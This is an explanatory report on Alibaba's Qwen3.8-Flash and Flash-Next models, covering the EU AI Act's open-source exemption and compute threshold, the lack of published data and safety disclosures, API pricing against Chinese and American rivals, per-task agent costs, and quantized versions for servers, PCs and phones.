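To qualify, a company must publish the model's parameters and information about its architecture and use. It must also release the model under a free and open-source licence that "allows for the access, usage, modification, and distribution of the model". Alibaba has published the parameters and described the architecture in detail, so the licence is the main obstacle.

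The rule about displaying the model's name may be acceptable, because the Act's recitals allow an open-source licence to require credit for the original developer. The separate-licence rule is a much bigger problem, because it denies a group of companies free commercial use. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a model doesn't qualify if users must obtain separate commercial licences for specific uses. On that reading, Flash-Next doesn't qualify, but the guidelines aren't binding and the EU's courts have the final word.

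The practical effect on Alibaba is probably small. It sells Flash in the EU as a paid service, which the exemption doesn't cover, so it needs documentation for Flash anyway, and much of that should serve for Flash-Next. Even if Alibaba had chosen Apache 2.0, it would still have had to adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

#### How far the model is from the systemic-risk threshold

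The Act places further duties on models with "systemic risk", including adversarial testing and the reporting of serious incidents. No open-source licence removes these. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOPs. With 6 billion active parameters, the usual estimate gives:

6 × 6 billion × training tokens = 10²⁵

training tokens ≈ 280 trillion

That is almost eight times the 36 trillion tokens in Qwen3's training data. Alibaba hasn't published Flash-Next's token count, but pre-training on 36 trillion tokens would have taken about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, or 13% of the threshold.

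Even if all the training texts had been 262,144 tokens long, the extra computation for full attention would have raised the total to only about half the threshold. Post-training counts too, but if pre-training used 13% of the threshold, post-training would need almost seven times as much computation as pre-training for the total to reach 10²⁵. Flash-Next is therefore very unlikely to cross the threshold. The Commission can still designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as its capabilities or its number of users.

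### What did Alibaba disclose about training data and safety tests?

Neither the technical report nor the model card describes the training data in any detail. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* doesn't identify the sources, the proportion of each language or the date of the newest text. Outsiders therefore can't use these documents to check whether the data included copyrighted books or benchmark questions.

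The report contains little about post-training either. According to its introduction, it evaluates both the base and post-trained models, but the evaluation section covers only base models.

Alibaba disclosed more about how it post-trained Qwen3.8-Max. It trained that model in QwenWork and other harnesses, on tasks ranging from short jobs to ones that took several days. A reward system graded the results by running code and checking text and images against set criteria, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*. Alibaba may have trained Flash-Next in a similar way, but the technical report doesn't confirm it.

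The two documents also contain no safety results. All 22 tests on the model card measure ability, rather than, for example, whether the model refuses to help with a cyberattack or follows malicious instructions hidden in a web page. Alibaba may have run such tests without publishing them. The AI Act doesn't require adversarial testing for a model below the systemic-risk threshold unless the Commission designates it as posing systemic risk.

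This gap matters more for an agent than for a chatbot, because an agent can delete files or send messages. QwenWork requires the user's approval before running some dangerous commands, but that protection doesn't come with the downloaded parameters. Anyone who gives Flash-Next access to a computer through other software should check which actions that software allows without approval.

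## How cheap is Qwen3.8-Flash?

Qwen3.8-Flash costs 0.8 yuan per million input tokens and 2.7 yuan per million output tokens in China, or $0.15 and $0.47 abroad. That is very cheap for a model of its ability, though a few rivals charge less. Alibaba's claim that it costs as little as a third as much as DeepSeek-V4-Flash was true only in comparison with DeepSeek's weekday peak rates. Agents reread the same text many times, so the cost of running them depends heavily on the price of cached input, for which DeepSeek often charges less.

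### What Alibaba charges

Alibaba announced launch prices of 1 yuan for input and 3 yuan for output on the evening of 26 August and cut them from noon the next day, according to 第一财经's *阿里云：8月27日12时起下调Qwen3.8-Flash模型模式计费单价* (2026). The new prices then held. Alibaba Cloud still listed them for Beijing in early November, and on 16 November the price tracker ModelIndex.ai showed $0.15 and $0.47 on its page *Qwen4 Max API Pricing & Speed* (2026).

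| Price per million tokens | Input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing, and "global" deployments elsewhere | 0.8 yuan | 0.1 yuan | 2.7 yuan |
| Singapore, and deployments limited to the EU, the US or Hong Kong | 1.094 yuan ($0.15) | 0.117 yuan ($0.016) | 3.427 yuan ($0.47) |

A customer in Frankfurt can choose either rate. The EU-only option costs 37% more for input and 27% more for output.

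Cached input is text that the server has already processed. If a request starts with the same text as an earlier one, the server can reuse its stored results, and in Beijing Alibaba then charges an eighth of the normal input price. Customers can also pay 1.25 yuan per million tokens to have a particular text stored. This saves money the first time they reuse the text, since storing a million tokens and reading them once more costs 1.35 yuan, while sending them twice at the normal price costs 1.60.

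Unlike some rivals, Alibaba adds no surcharge for long prompts. Xiaomi, for example, doubles the price of MiMo-V2.5 Pro above 256,000 tokens, according to the price comparison in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate* (Franzen, 2026). Even the longest prompt Flash accepts in thinking mode costs about 0.79 yuan in Beijing.

### Is it a third of DeepSeek's price?

In a launch statement printed by 华尔街见闻, Alibaba said Qwen3.8-Flash's price was "as low as" a third of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's. TechNode reported that from 17 August, V4-Flash cost 3 yuan for input and 9 yuan for output at peak hours, and half as much at other times. Qwen3.8-Flash's launch price was exactly a third of the peak rate and two-thirds of the off-peak rate.

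The peak rate applies from 9:00 to 12:00 and from 14:00 to 18:00 Beijing time. DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* limits it to Monday through Friday, so it covers 35 of the week's 168 hours. A customer who sent requests evenly around the clock would have paid DeepSeek an average of 1.81 yuan for input and 5.44 for output. Alibaba's launch price was 55% of that. An office that uses the model during the Chinese working day would come much closer to the advertised saving.

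After the price cut on 27 August, Flash cost 27% of DeepSeek's peak rate for input and 30% for output. Abroad, its dollar prices were 34% of DeepSeek's peak rate for input and 36% for output.

The price comparison depends as much on the date as on the hour. It favored Alibaba so strongly at launch partly because DeepSeek had raised its prices nine days earlier. Until that increase in mid-August, DeepSeek charged 2 yuan for V4-Flash output, so Alibaba's launch price of 3 yuan would have been 50% higher.

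It was also soon out of date. On 10 September, DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash at off-peak prices of $0.15 for input and $0.60 for output, which double at peak hours. Its off-peak input price is the same as Qwen3.8-Flash's price abroad. Its cached input costs $0.003, less than a fifth of Alibaba's $0.016.

Other companies can also host DeepSeek's open-weight models and compete on price. On 4 December, V4-Flash cost $0.045 for input and $0.27 for output on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models, according to overfeed.news' *DeepSeek cuts V4 Flash input price by 65.4%* (2026). That is 30% of Flash's overseas input price and 57% of its overseas output price. Marketplace prices are volatile, though, and the input price had been $0.13 the day before.

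### Why price per token isn't price per task

A model has no memory between requests, so an agent's harness normally sends the whole history again at every step. Suppose a coding task takes 50 steps. The first prompt has 10,000 tokens of instructions, and each step adds 2,000 tokens to the history, of which the model writes 500 and its tools return 1,500. With N steps, a first prompt of P tokens and A tokens added per step, the total input is:

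total input = N × P + A × N(N − 1) / 2

For this task, that gives 500,000 + 2,450,000 = 2.95 million input tokens, although the final prompt is only 108,000 tokens long. The model writes 25,000 tokens in total. Because of the N(N − 1) term, a task with 100 steps would need 10.9 million input tokens, almost four times as many.

At Beijing prices, the 50-step task costs:

- **Without caching:** 2.95 million input tokens at 0.8 yuan cost 2.36 yuan, and the output costs 0.07 yuan. The total is 2.43 yuan.
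- **With caching:** the 108,000 new input tokens cost 0.09 yuan, the 2.84 million repeated ones cost 0.28 yuan, and the output costs 0.07 yuan. The total is 0.44 yuan.

Caching cuts the cost by 82%, but repeated text still makes up about two-thirds of the bill. The table shows what the same task would cost at the late-August prices of Flash's two closest Chinese rivals. Zhipu, another Chinese developer, released GLM-5.3-Flash on the same evening as Flash.

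| Model | Input | Cached input | Output | Task without caching | Task with caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 0.8 | 0.1 | 2.7 | 2.43 | 0.44 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash, standard price | 0.8 | 0.23 | 2.8 | 2.43 | 0.81 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, off-peak | 1.5 | 0.05 | 4.5 | 4.54 | 0.42 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, peak | 3 | 0.10 | 9 | 9.08 | 0.83 |

The first three columns of prices are in yuan per million tokens, and the last two are in yuan per task.

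With caching, Flash costs about half as much as DeepSeek at peak hours, rather than a third, and slightly more than DeepSeek off-peak. GLM-5.3-Flash has almost the same headline prices as Flash but costs nearly twice as much for this task.

These totals assume that the server finds every repeated token in its cache. If it misses one in ten, the cost rises to 0.64 yuan with Flash and 0.83 yuan with DeepSeek off-peak, so Flash becomes the cheaper of the two. Measuring the share of cached tokens in a real workload would help a developer choose between them.

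For very long histories, the price of cached input can determine which model is cheapest. Franzen calculated that rereading a 500,000-token text from the cache 100 times would cost $0.15 with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash off-peak, $15 with Kimi K3 and $25 with Claude Opus 5. Qwen3.8-Flash would cost $0.80 at Alibaba's overseas rate.

#### Measured cost per task

The example also assumes that every model uses the same number of tokens, but token use differs widely between models. Artificial Analysis measured Flash-Next's average cost per task in its Intelligence Index, at the token prices Alibaba charges for Flash abroad.

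| | Flash-Next | Claude Sonnet 5 (high) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input price per million tokens | $0.15 | $2.00 | 13 |
| Output price per million tokens | $0.47 | $10.00 | 21 |
| Output tokens per task | 108,000 | 44,000 | 0.4 |
| Cost per task | $0.37 | $1.79 | 4.8 |

Sonnet's tokens cost 13 to 21 times as much as Flash-Next's, but running tasks with Sonnet cost only 4.8 times as much, partly because Flash-Next generated about 2.5 times as many tokens. Two-thirds of Flash-Next's tokens were reasoning before its answers or between actions.

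Output was only a small part of Flash-Next's cost, though. At $0.47 per million tokens, its 108,000 output tokens cost about five cents, and input cost the other 32 cents. Sonnet's output cost about 44 cents per task, and its input cost $1.35. If both models had a similar share of cached tokens, Flash-Next must have processed about three times as much input as Sonnet, probably because it took more steps or its tools returned longer results.

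Flash-Next is still far cheaper than Sonnet, and it scored higher on the index. Sonnet's average token price, as listed by Artificial Analysis, is 17 times Flash-Next's, but someone who budgeted for Flash-Next by dividing a Sonnet bill by 17 would spend more than three times as much as planned.

Qwen3.8-Max shows the same effect more clearly. Alibaba charged 20% less for its input and output tokens than for those of Qwen3.7-Max, and half as much for cached input, but the cost of an index task rose from $0.53 to $1.14. The Decoder traced the increase to longer runs on GDPval-AA, a test of professional work, where the new model took 64 steps per task instead of 14. Input tokens grew 15-fold because the test sends the full history at every step.

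A newer model can also reverse the effect. In November, Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max, which has lower prices and uses fewer tokens. The average cost of a task on Alibaba's own Work360 test fell from 26.58 to 11.16 yuan, according to TechNode's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with lower API prices and a million-token context window* (2026). Input and output prices fell by only 25%, so more than half of the 58% saving came from using fewer tokens or from cheaper cached input.

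### The Chinese price war in 2026

Alibaba released Flash after a summer in which Chinese developers first cut prices and then raised them sharply. In June, DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Tencent Cloud announced cuts that exceeded 90% for several models, as 证券日报 reported in *技术突破驱动成本下降 多款国产大模型宣布降价* (2026). In July, Moonshot priced Kimi K3's output at 100 yuan per million tokens, more than three times the price of its earlier K2.6. Zhipu had already raised its main model's output price to 28 yuan.

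DeepSeek's price increase in August affected Flash's market most directly. DeepSeek raised the output price of V4-Flash from 2 yuan to 4.5 off-peak and 9 at peak hours, and that of the larger V4-Pro from 6 yuan to 13.5 off-peak and 27 at peak hours. *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times* (Rai, 2026) quotes the company as saying it wanted "to allocate resources more reasonably". The higher daytime price encourages customers to move work to quieter hours.

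China's daily token use reached about 500 trillion in June 2026, nearly four times the level of December 2025, according to a report by the state-run China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), summarised in 凤凰网's *一天烧掉500万亿词元，价格还涨了近一倍* (2026). CAICT's standardised average price for Chinese models rose from 6.8 yuan in the second half of 2025 to 13.46 yuan in the first eight months of 2026, which the article described as the end of a two-year price war. The foreign models in CAICT's sample averaged 117.8 yuan.

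American companies, by contrast, were cutting prices. OpenAI cut the price of its small GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%, to $0.20 for input and $1.20 for output, and Google launched Gemini 3.7 Flash at half the price of its predecessor. 虎嗅网's *Kimi涨价、OpenAI降价* (2026) also reported that Anthropic had cancelled a planned 50% increase for Claude Sonnet 5. All three models still cost more per token than Qwen3.8-Flash.

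The price war among cheap Chinese models restarted within ten days of DeepSeek raising its prices. 晚点LatePost's *智谱推出对标DeepSeek的轻量旗舰模型，由10万国产卡支持* reported that calls to V4-Flash on the coding platform OpenCode had fallen by half, and described the lost demand as an opening for rivals. Zhipu and Alibaba both took advantage of this opening on 26 August.

Zhipu priced GLM-5.3-Flash at 0.8 yuan for input and 2.8 for output, and halved both for the first two weeks. The next day, Alibaba cut Flash to 0.8 and 2.7 yuan. The timing strongly suggests that Alibaba was responding to Zhipu. But with the discount, GLM-5.3-Flash cost 0.4 and 1.4 yuan, as 爱范儿's *DeepSeek的斩杀线一夜被斩杀，便宜大碗才是真旗舰* (2026) noted, so Flash wasn't the cheapest model released that evening.

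The discounts continued in September. From the 3rd to the 20th, Zhipu let subscribers to its coding plan use GLM-5.3-Flash for free in its ZCode program between 11 p.m. and 9 a.m. (每日经济新闻, *智谱：GLM-5.3-Flash限时开启夜间免费畅用*, 2026). A week after the offer began, DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash at lower prices than V4-Flash.

Qwen3.8-Flash was among the cheapest models internationally in Franzen's September comparison, but not the cheapest. Xiaomi charged $0.10 for input and $0.30 for output on MiMo-V2.5 Flash, and Meta offered a "Contributor" rate of $0.10 for input and $0.20 for output on some versions of Muse Spark. MiniMax-M3 cost $0.30 for input and $1.20 for output.

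### Does Alibaba make money at this price?

Alibaba has said the cost of running the model fell sharply but has given no figure, so outsiders can only estimate whether the price covers that cost.

The architecture should keep the cost low. Each token needs about a third as much arithmetic as with Qwen3.7-Plus, and sparse attention reduces the arithmetic further on long prompts. A server can also keep more conversations on each GPU because the KV cache is small and the n-gram table is stored in cheaper memory.

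A rough calculation gives an idea of the scale. Each input token takes about 12 billion operations. Suppose a GPU can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, achieves 20% of that in practice and costs $2 an hour:

0.2 × 10¹⁵ ÷ (12 × 10⁹) ≈ 16,700 tokens per second, or 60 million per hour

$2 ÷ 60 ≈ $0.03 per million input tokens

That is about a fifth of the overseas input price. The GPU figures are assumptions, since Alibaba hasn't disclosed which chips it uses or what they cost. The estimate leaves out attention computation, idle machines, staff and research. Output costs more per token because the model generates tokens one at a time, which uses the GPU's arithmetic capacity less efficiently.

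Qwen3.8-Max has about 16 times as many active parameters as Flash, and 爱范儿 reported that it cost 12 times as much as Flash did at launch. After the price cut on 27 August, Max cost 15 times as much for input and about 13 times as much for output. Flash's price is therefore roughly in line with its size, which would be surprising if Alibaba had singled it out as a loss-making promotion. Alibaba could still be losing money on both models.

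Outside estimates of profit are only loosely relevant to Flash. 虎嗅网's commentary put gross margins on Chinese model APIs at 20–40%, but that figure covers the industry and predates Flash. 晚点LatePost called running models a high-margin business if one ignores the costs of buying computing power and doing research, two of a developer's largest.

DeepSeek's August price increase is the clearest sign that low prices can become unsustainable. According to 晚点LatePost, DeepSeek's official explanation was that computing power was scarce and that prolonged low prices would eat into its cash flow. Alibaba has other businesses that could cover a loss for longer.

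Prices from independent hosts would be better evidence, because a company that only rents out computing power can't sell below cost for long. The low OpenRouter prices for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 304 billion parameters, suggest that a host could serve the smaller Flash-Next for less than Alibaba charges. But Flash-Next's licence requires hosts to get Alibaba's agreement before selling access, which limits the competition that would show whether they can.

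## What does it take to run the model on one's own hardware?

A computer with 96 GB of memory can run a 3-bit version of Flash-Next, and a Mac with 64 GB can run it if the n-gram table stays on the SSD. A single 96 GB graphics card generates about 150 tokens per second for one user. Compressing the experts to 4 bits reduces quality very little. Most compressed versions still take up roughly 75 to 190 GB, because the computer has to store all 180 billion parameters even though each token uses only 6 billion.

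### Memory and speed

The total parameter count determines how much storage the model needs, while the active parameters largely determine its speed. When a model writes for one user, it usually spends most of its time reading the active parameters from memory, which it has to do for every token. At 4.5 bits each, 6 billion parameters take up 3.4 GB, so a computer that reads 400 GB per second could write at most about 120 tokens per second. A dense model with 125 billion parameters would have to read 70 GB for each token, which would limit the same computer to about six tokens per second.

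| Format | All 180 billion parameters at that precision | Actual files |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit (BF16) | 360 GB | 360 GB |
| 8-bit (FP8) | 180 GB | 186 GB |
| 4-bit (NVFP4) | 90 GB | 135 GB |

The 8-bit row is Alibaba's official FP8 release. *Qwen/Qwen3.8-Flash-Next*, a guide from the project behind the model-serving program vLLM, lists it at 172.78 GiB. Some accounts give the size as 173 GB, but a gibibyte (GiB) is 7% larger than a gigabyte. The 4-bit files are much larger than 90 GB because only the experts are in 4 bits. The experts take up 68 GB, including the extra numbers that the format needs, while the n-gram table takes up 51 GB at 8 bits and everything else takes up 16 GB at 16 bits.

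The text needs memory too, up to 6.4 GB for a full native context window at 16-bit precision.

### How quantization works

Quantization stores each parameter with fewer bits. NVFP4 uses four bits, which can represent only 16 different values, so it divides the parameters into small groups and stores a scale for each group. The available values are 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, each with a plus or minus sign. If a group contains the parameters 0.29, −0.12, 0.06 and 0.60, and its scale is 0.1, dividing by the scale gives 2.9, −1.2, 0.6 and 6, which round to 3, −1, 0.5 and 6. When the model uses the parameters, it multiplies the rounded values by the scale and gets 0.30, −0.10, 0.05 and 0.60.

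NVFP4 uses groups of 16 with an 8-bit scale, for an average of 4.5 bits per parameter. Other 4-bit formats make different choices:

- MXFP4 uses groups of 32, and its scales can only be powers of two, so they fit each group less closely.
- INT4 spaces its 16 values evenly. The version in MLX, Apple's machine-learning software, uses groups of 64.
- AWQ adjusts the scales to protect the parameters that multiply the largest inputs. yobo2u, in *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next-AWQ*, offers a version of this kind that runs in vLLM.

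### The main compressed versions

Most 4-bit versions for servers use NVFP4 because Nvidia's recent Blackwell GPUs can calculate in it directly. RadixArk's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next-NVFP4* (2026) and NVIDIA's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next-NVFP4* (2026) both compress the routed experts to 4 bits, use the official 8-bit n-gram table, and leave the attention layers, DeltaNet layers and shared experts unchanged. dabsLabs's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next — NVFP4* (2026) keeps the table at 16 bits, which adds 51 GB. When dabsLabs published its files, it had checked them numerically but had not yet run the model from them.

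People who run the model on personal computers usually use GGUF, the file format of the program llama.cpp. Unsloth offers GGUF files in ten sizes. These compress almost the whole model but keep the n-gram table at 4 bits or more.

| Version | Compressed | Left at 16 bits | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official FP8 | Routed experts and n-gram table to 8 bits | The rest | 186 GB |
| RadixArk NVFP4 | Routed experts to 4 bits, table to 8 | The rest | 135 GB |
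| NVIDIA NVFP4 | The same, plus the drafting module's experts to 8 bits | The rest | About 133 GB |
| dabsLabs NVFP4 | Routed experts to 4 bits | The rest, including the table | About 187 GB |
| MLX INT4 | Most of the main model to 4 bits | Some small parts | About 74 GB, without the table |
| Unsloth GGUF | Nearly everything, to between 1 and 8 bits | Very little | 73 to 188 GB |

The names of the smallest GGUF files are misleading. The "1-bit" file is 72.5 GB, or more than 3 bits per parameter. Atomic Chat's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next-GGUF* partly explains why. The most aggressive llama.cpp formats need rows whose length is a multiple of 256, but one of the three matrices in each expert has rows of length 640, so those matrices can't go below 4.25 bits per parameter. Together with a 4-bit n-gram table, they take up at least 47 GB in any such file.

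### How much quality does compression cost?

Compressing only the routed experts does little measurable harm. NVIDIA compared its 4-bit version with the official 8-bit one on nine tests, including science questions, long texts and command-line work. The 4-bit version scored higher on five and lower on four, by at most 0.7 points. *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next-fp8* reports a smaller test of 200 school mathematics problems, on which the 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit versions scored 95.0%, 96.5% and 96.0%, differences well within chance.

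The choice of format matters more when the other layers are compressed too. Kang and colleagues measured the change in perplexity, a measure of prediction error, relative to the official 8-bit files. "Block-scaled integers" in the table is their own format and uses 4.5 bits per parameter.

| 4-bit format | Routed experts only | Attention, DeltaNet and shared experts as well |
|---|---|---|
| Block-scaled integers | −0.1% | +3.9% |
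| NVFP4, with the best scales | 0.0% | +5.5% |
| INT4 (MLX) | +2.1% | +7.2% |
| MXFP4 (MLX) | −0.9% | +11.8% |

According to the study's text, compressing only the experts causes a loss of 0.4% or less, but the study's INT4 results show a loss of 2.1%.

MXFP4's negative figure doesn't mean that compression improved the model, because perplexity depends only on the probability the model gives to the word that actually comes next, and some errors can raise that probability by luck. KL divergence compares all the probabilities with those of the original model, and by that measure MXFP4 was the worst format, at 0.094, compared with 0.055 for NVFP4. With the other layers compressed as well, the MXFP4 version solved 91.0% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, and the block-scaled version solved 95.3%.

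In a variant with larger blocks, keeping the non-expert matrices at 8 bits reduced the rise in perplexity from 6.6% to 1.1%. Those matrices have only about 3 billion parameters, so the extra precision adds about 1.5 GB.

Compression can also change a model's behaviour in ways that test scores don't show. RadixArk found that its 4-bit version kept its accuracy on mathematics but tended to write more than the original on long agent tasks. Generating the extra text could use up some of the time saved by compression.

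#### Choosing a GGUF file

Unsloth measured how often each of its files gives the same most likely next token as the original model.

| File | Size | Same most likely token | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-bit (IQ1_S) | 72.5 GB | 77.3% | 0.396 |
| 2-bit (Q2_K_XL) | 78.9 GB | 82.7% | 0.225 |
| 3-bit (Q3_K_XL) | 90.0 GB | 88.3% | 0.107 |
| 4-bit (Q4_K_XL) | 111.3 GB | 92.3% | 0.047 |
| 5-bit (Q5_K_XL) | 158.3 GB | 93.7% | 0.030 |
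| 8-bit (Q8_0) | 188.2 GB | 94.1% | 0.027 |

These percentages measure how often each file chooses the same word as the original model. Often two words fit almost equally well, and a tiny change in the numbers can switch their order, so a different choice isn't necessarily worse. Even the 8-bit file agrees with the original only 94% of the time, so 94% is a more sensible standard than 100%. The 4-bit file falls less than two points short of that, and the 5-bit file recovers most of the difference but is 47 GB larger. The 2-bit file is much closer to the original than the smallest file is, and only 6.4 GB larger.

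### Moving the n-gram table out of GPU memory

The n-gram table can stay in ordinary memory because the software can fetch its rows ahead of time. When LMSYS moved it there in SGLang on a server with four H200 GPUs, the weights on each GPU shrank from 83.91 to 60.45 GiB, and speed barely changed. The freed space let the server cache 3.28 million tokens, up from 1.84 million.

An SSD is also fast enough to hold the n-gram table. Atomic Chat ran an 85 GB version of the model on a MacBook with 64 GB of memory by leaving the 39 GB table on the SSD. At 36 tokens per second, the model reads only about 3 MB of the table per second. Each read takes less than 0.1 milliseconds, compared with 28 milliseconds for the whole model to produce a token. The table has to be in its own file, because otherwise llama.cpp loads it into the Mac's graphics memory with the neighbouring weights and runs out of space.

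For the same type of Mac, Atomic Chat recommends a newer 93 GB version that keeps 54.5 GB in memory instead of 45.8. It raises perplexity by 2.6% over the original, compared with 10.2% for the smaller version. It stores its n-gram table in 6 bits, and using 8.5 bits made no measurable difference.

### What speeds do real machines reach?

The table gives speeds for a single user, in tokens per second. MTP is the drafting method explained below.

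| Hardware | Version | Speed | Text it can hold, or length tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Nvidia B200 GPUs | NVFP4 | 540 with MTP | – |
| One RTX PRO 6000 (96 GB), with 64 GB of free system memory | NVFP4, table in system memory | 148 with MTP, 83 without | 78,000 tokens in total, set up for 16 users |
| Two DGX Sparks (128 GB each) | NVFP4 | 47 with MTP | 1.48 million tokens in total, set up for 24 users |
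| One DGX Spark | NVFP4, table on SSD | 27.5 with MTP, 15.9 without | 93,000 to 174,000 tokens with MTP |
| Mac with M5 Max, 128 GB | MXFP4 | 41 | Tested with prompts of up to 8,192 tokens |
| MacBook with M5 Max, 64 GB | 3.84-bit GGUF, table on SSD | 36 | 32,768 tokens in the suggested settings |

#### Servers

The official FP8 files fit on a single Nvidia GB300, which has 288 GB of memory, but vLLM's guide recommends several GPUs for serving many users. On eight H100s with 80 GB each, the n-gram table has to go into system memory.

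Eight GPUs also can't split every matrix eight ways, because the FP8 files store scales for blocks 128 numbers wide and an eighth of an expert's 640 columns is only 80. The guide therefore places whole experts on each GPU, which is also faster.

One AMD MI355X, which also has 288 GB of memory, can run an MXFP4 version. With 8,000-token prompts, it produced 751 tokens per second across eight simultaneous requests and 1,282 across 32. The guide also has instructions for Huawei's Ascend chips, using two servers with eight 64 GB processors each.

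#### One large graphics card

On the RTX PRO 6000, the NVFP4 weights leave little room for cached tokens. LMSYS fitted a cache of only 78,000 tokens, shared among up to 16 requests, so each request gets fewer than 5,000 on average if all 16 are active. Much of the remaining space goes to the fixed-size memories of the Gated DeltaNet layers, because the server keeps several copies for each request.

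Someone who uses the card alone can reserve space for one request instead of 16. With these settings, a request needs about seven copies of 0.055 GiB each, so the change would free almost 6 GiB. That is enough for roughly 200,000 more tokens, which would bring the cache close to the full native window.

On the DGX Spark, the processor and GPU share 128 GB of memory, so moving the table from one to the other frees no memory, and the table has to go on the SSD. Starting the model then takes about ten minutes, or 55 minutes if the user hasn't deleted the table file left over from the previous start.

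Two Sparks connected by a fast network cable can hold the whole model in memory and process a 100,000-token prompt in about 35 to 42 seconds.

#### Consumer graphics cards and system memory

A desktop PC can divide the model between its graphics card and system memory. The parts that every token uses, including the output head, have about 4 billion parameters and take 8.5 GB at 16 bits, so they fit on a 12 GB card. The routed experts can stay in system memory. Each token uses 2.4 billion of their parameters, or 1.4 GB at 4.5 bits per parameter. If system memory supplies 80 GB per second, the PC could generate at most about 60 tokens per second. Real speeds will be lower because this estimate leaves out the graphics card's work and the time spent moving data between the card and system memory.

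Unsloth suggests that running the model from system memory instead of GPU memory may make relatively little difference. That seems optimistic. Without a graphics card, the same PC would have to read at least 3.4 GB per token, which would limit it to at most 24 tokens per second. Unsloth measured 100 tokens per second on an RTX PRO 6000 without drafting.

The model can also be split across several older cards. MindStudio's *How to Run Qwen3.8-Flash-Next Locally with llama.cpp* covers a machine with four RTX 3090s, which have 96 GB in total. The 90 GB 3-bit file fits but leaves little room for text unless the n-gram table is stored elsewhere. Nguyen and Trinh also had 96 GB across their four L4 cards, so they deleted experts to make room for text.

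### Running it on a phone

Krause went furthest in reducing memory. Millie 2, his compressed version of the model, is a 56.3 GB file that runs on an iPhone 18 Pro with 12 GB of memory. The phone keeps 32 of each layer's 512 experts in memory and reads the others from storage when it needs them. To avoid waiting for storage, it works one layer ahead:

1. While the phone is still computing one layer, a small predictor scores the experts for the next.
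2. It adds a bonus to the scores of experts already in memory, so these win close contests.
3. The phone starts reading any missing experts among the top ten.
4. When the next layer begins, its router chooses the best ten of the experts now in memory.

In a GPU simulation with 32 experts in memory, the bonus cut the typical number of reads per layer from five to one for each token. The disadvantage is that the model sometimes uses an expert it would not otherwise have used. Krause adapted the compressed model by training it under these restrictions, changing only the scales.

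Millie 2 handles long texts in a similar way. It keeps an index of the whole text in memory and most of the keys and values in storage. Even with a million-token text, it needs about 6 GB of weights and attention data in memory at a time.

Krause also made a 36.9 GB "ternary" version, in which each expert parameter is −1, 0 or 1 times a scale. The table compares both versions with the original on GPUs that simulated the phone's limits on experts.

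| Test | Original | 3-bit experts | Ternary |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 80.6 | 78.4 | 75.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line work) | 73.0 | 68.5 | 53.9 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming problems) | 91.2 | 89.7 | 83.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 90.4 | 90.4 | 84.3 |

The 3-bit version loses surprisingly little performance, while the ternary one is much weaker on long agent tasks. Running on the phone itself, the 3-bit version completed 45 of 70 browser tasks, compared with 43 for the original on a server. But none of Krause's tests measures simple factual recall, the ability that depends most on the n-gram table. The 3-bit version compresses that table to about one bit per parameter, so it may have lost more factual knowledge than these scores suggest.

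The phone wrote 14.1 tokens per second over the first 128 tokens of an answer, but averaged 8.8 over 8,192 tokens. With a million-token document, it wrote 9.9 tokens per second, not counting the time to read the document. Near the end of the document, it read about 61 tokens per second. At that rate, reading the whole document would take four and a half hours, although the earlier parts should go faster. An hour of continuous writing with the ternary version used 35% of the battery.

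The same method helps on small laptops. On a MacBook Air with 24 GB of memory, the 3-bit version generated 20 tokens per second and used less than 7 GiB.

### How drafting makes the model faster

Flash-Next's multi-token prediction (MTP) module usually drafts three tokens, and the main model checks them all in one pass. For example, after "The Eiffel Tower is in", the module might draft "Paris", a comma and "Germany". The main model accepts the first two and replaces "Germany" with "France", so one pass produces three tokens. If all three drafts are right, the main model adds a fourth token. Drafting doesn't reduce quality, because the main model checks or supplies every token.

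If the main model accepts each draft with probability p, the average number of tokens per pass is:

1 + p + p² + p³

On one RTX PRO 6000, LMSYS measured an average of 3.3, or a p of about 87%. On two DGX Sparks, the average was 3.5 to 3.7 for direct answers but only about 2.5 when the model was reasoning, or a p of about 69%. Reasoning is on by default, so most users will probably get an average closer to 2.5.

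The speed gain is smaller than these averages because drafting takes time and checking four tokens at once can require up to 40 experts per layer instead of ten. On the RTX PRO 6000, drafting raised the single-user speed from 83 to 148 tokens per second, a factor of 1.8. With 16 simultaneous requests, the gain fell to 17% because the GPU was already using each read of the weights for many tokens.

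With its GGUF files, Unsloth measured a similar speedup on the same type of card, from 100 to 170 tokens per second, and smaller gains on machines with slower memory, such as older Macs. The module needs an extra 1.9 GB of memory at 4 bits and 5.2 GB at 16 bits.

### Which software supports it?

At launch, most people needed special builds of the software that runs the model. SGLang's code for it was ready but not yet in the main version, and senfu's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next-NVFP4* told users to build SGLang from a separate branch. vLLM users needed a dedicated image, a package containing the program and everything it depends on. Atomic Chat's files required a llama.cpp build with a proposed change, and Unsloth still listed support in its desktop app as coming soon.

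The model now runs in ordinary releases of SGLang (version 0.5.22 or later) and vLLM (version 0.30.0 or later), and in current versions of llama.cpp and Unsloth Desktop.

Some gaps remain:

- Drafting in llama.cpp requires Unsloth's modified version, although Unsloth Desktop turns it on automatically.
- On AMD GPUs, vLLM can't yet move the n-gram table to system memory. SGLang can, but the user has to switch it on.
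- vLLM doesn't support the model on Intel GPUs or Google's TPUs.
- For Macs, Kang and colleagues still relied on a proposed addition to Apple's MLX software in their November study.

vLLM's guide tested starting the model with its full 262,144-token context window, but didn't test a request of that length. Anyone who needs the whole window should try a prompt of that size before relying on it.

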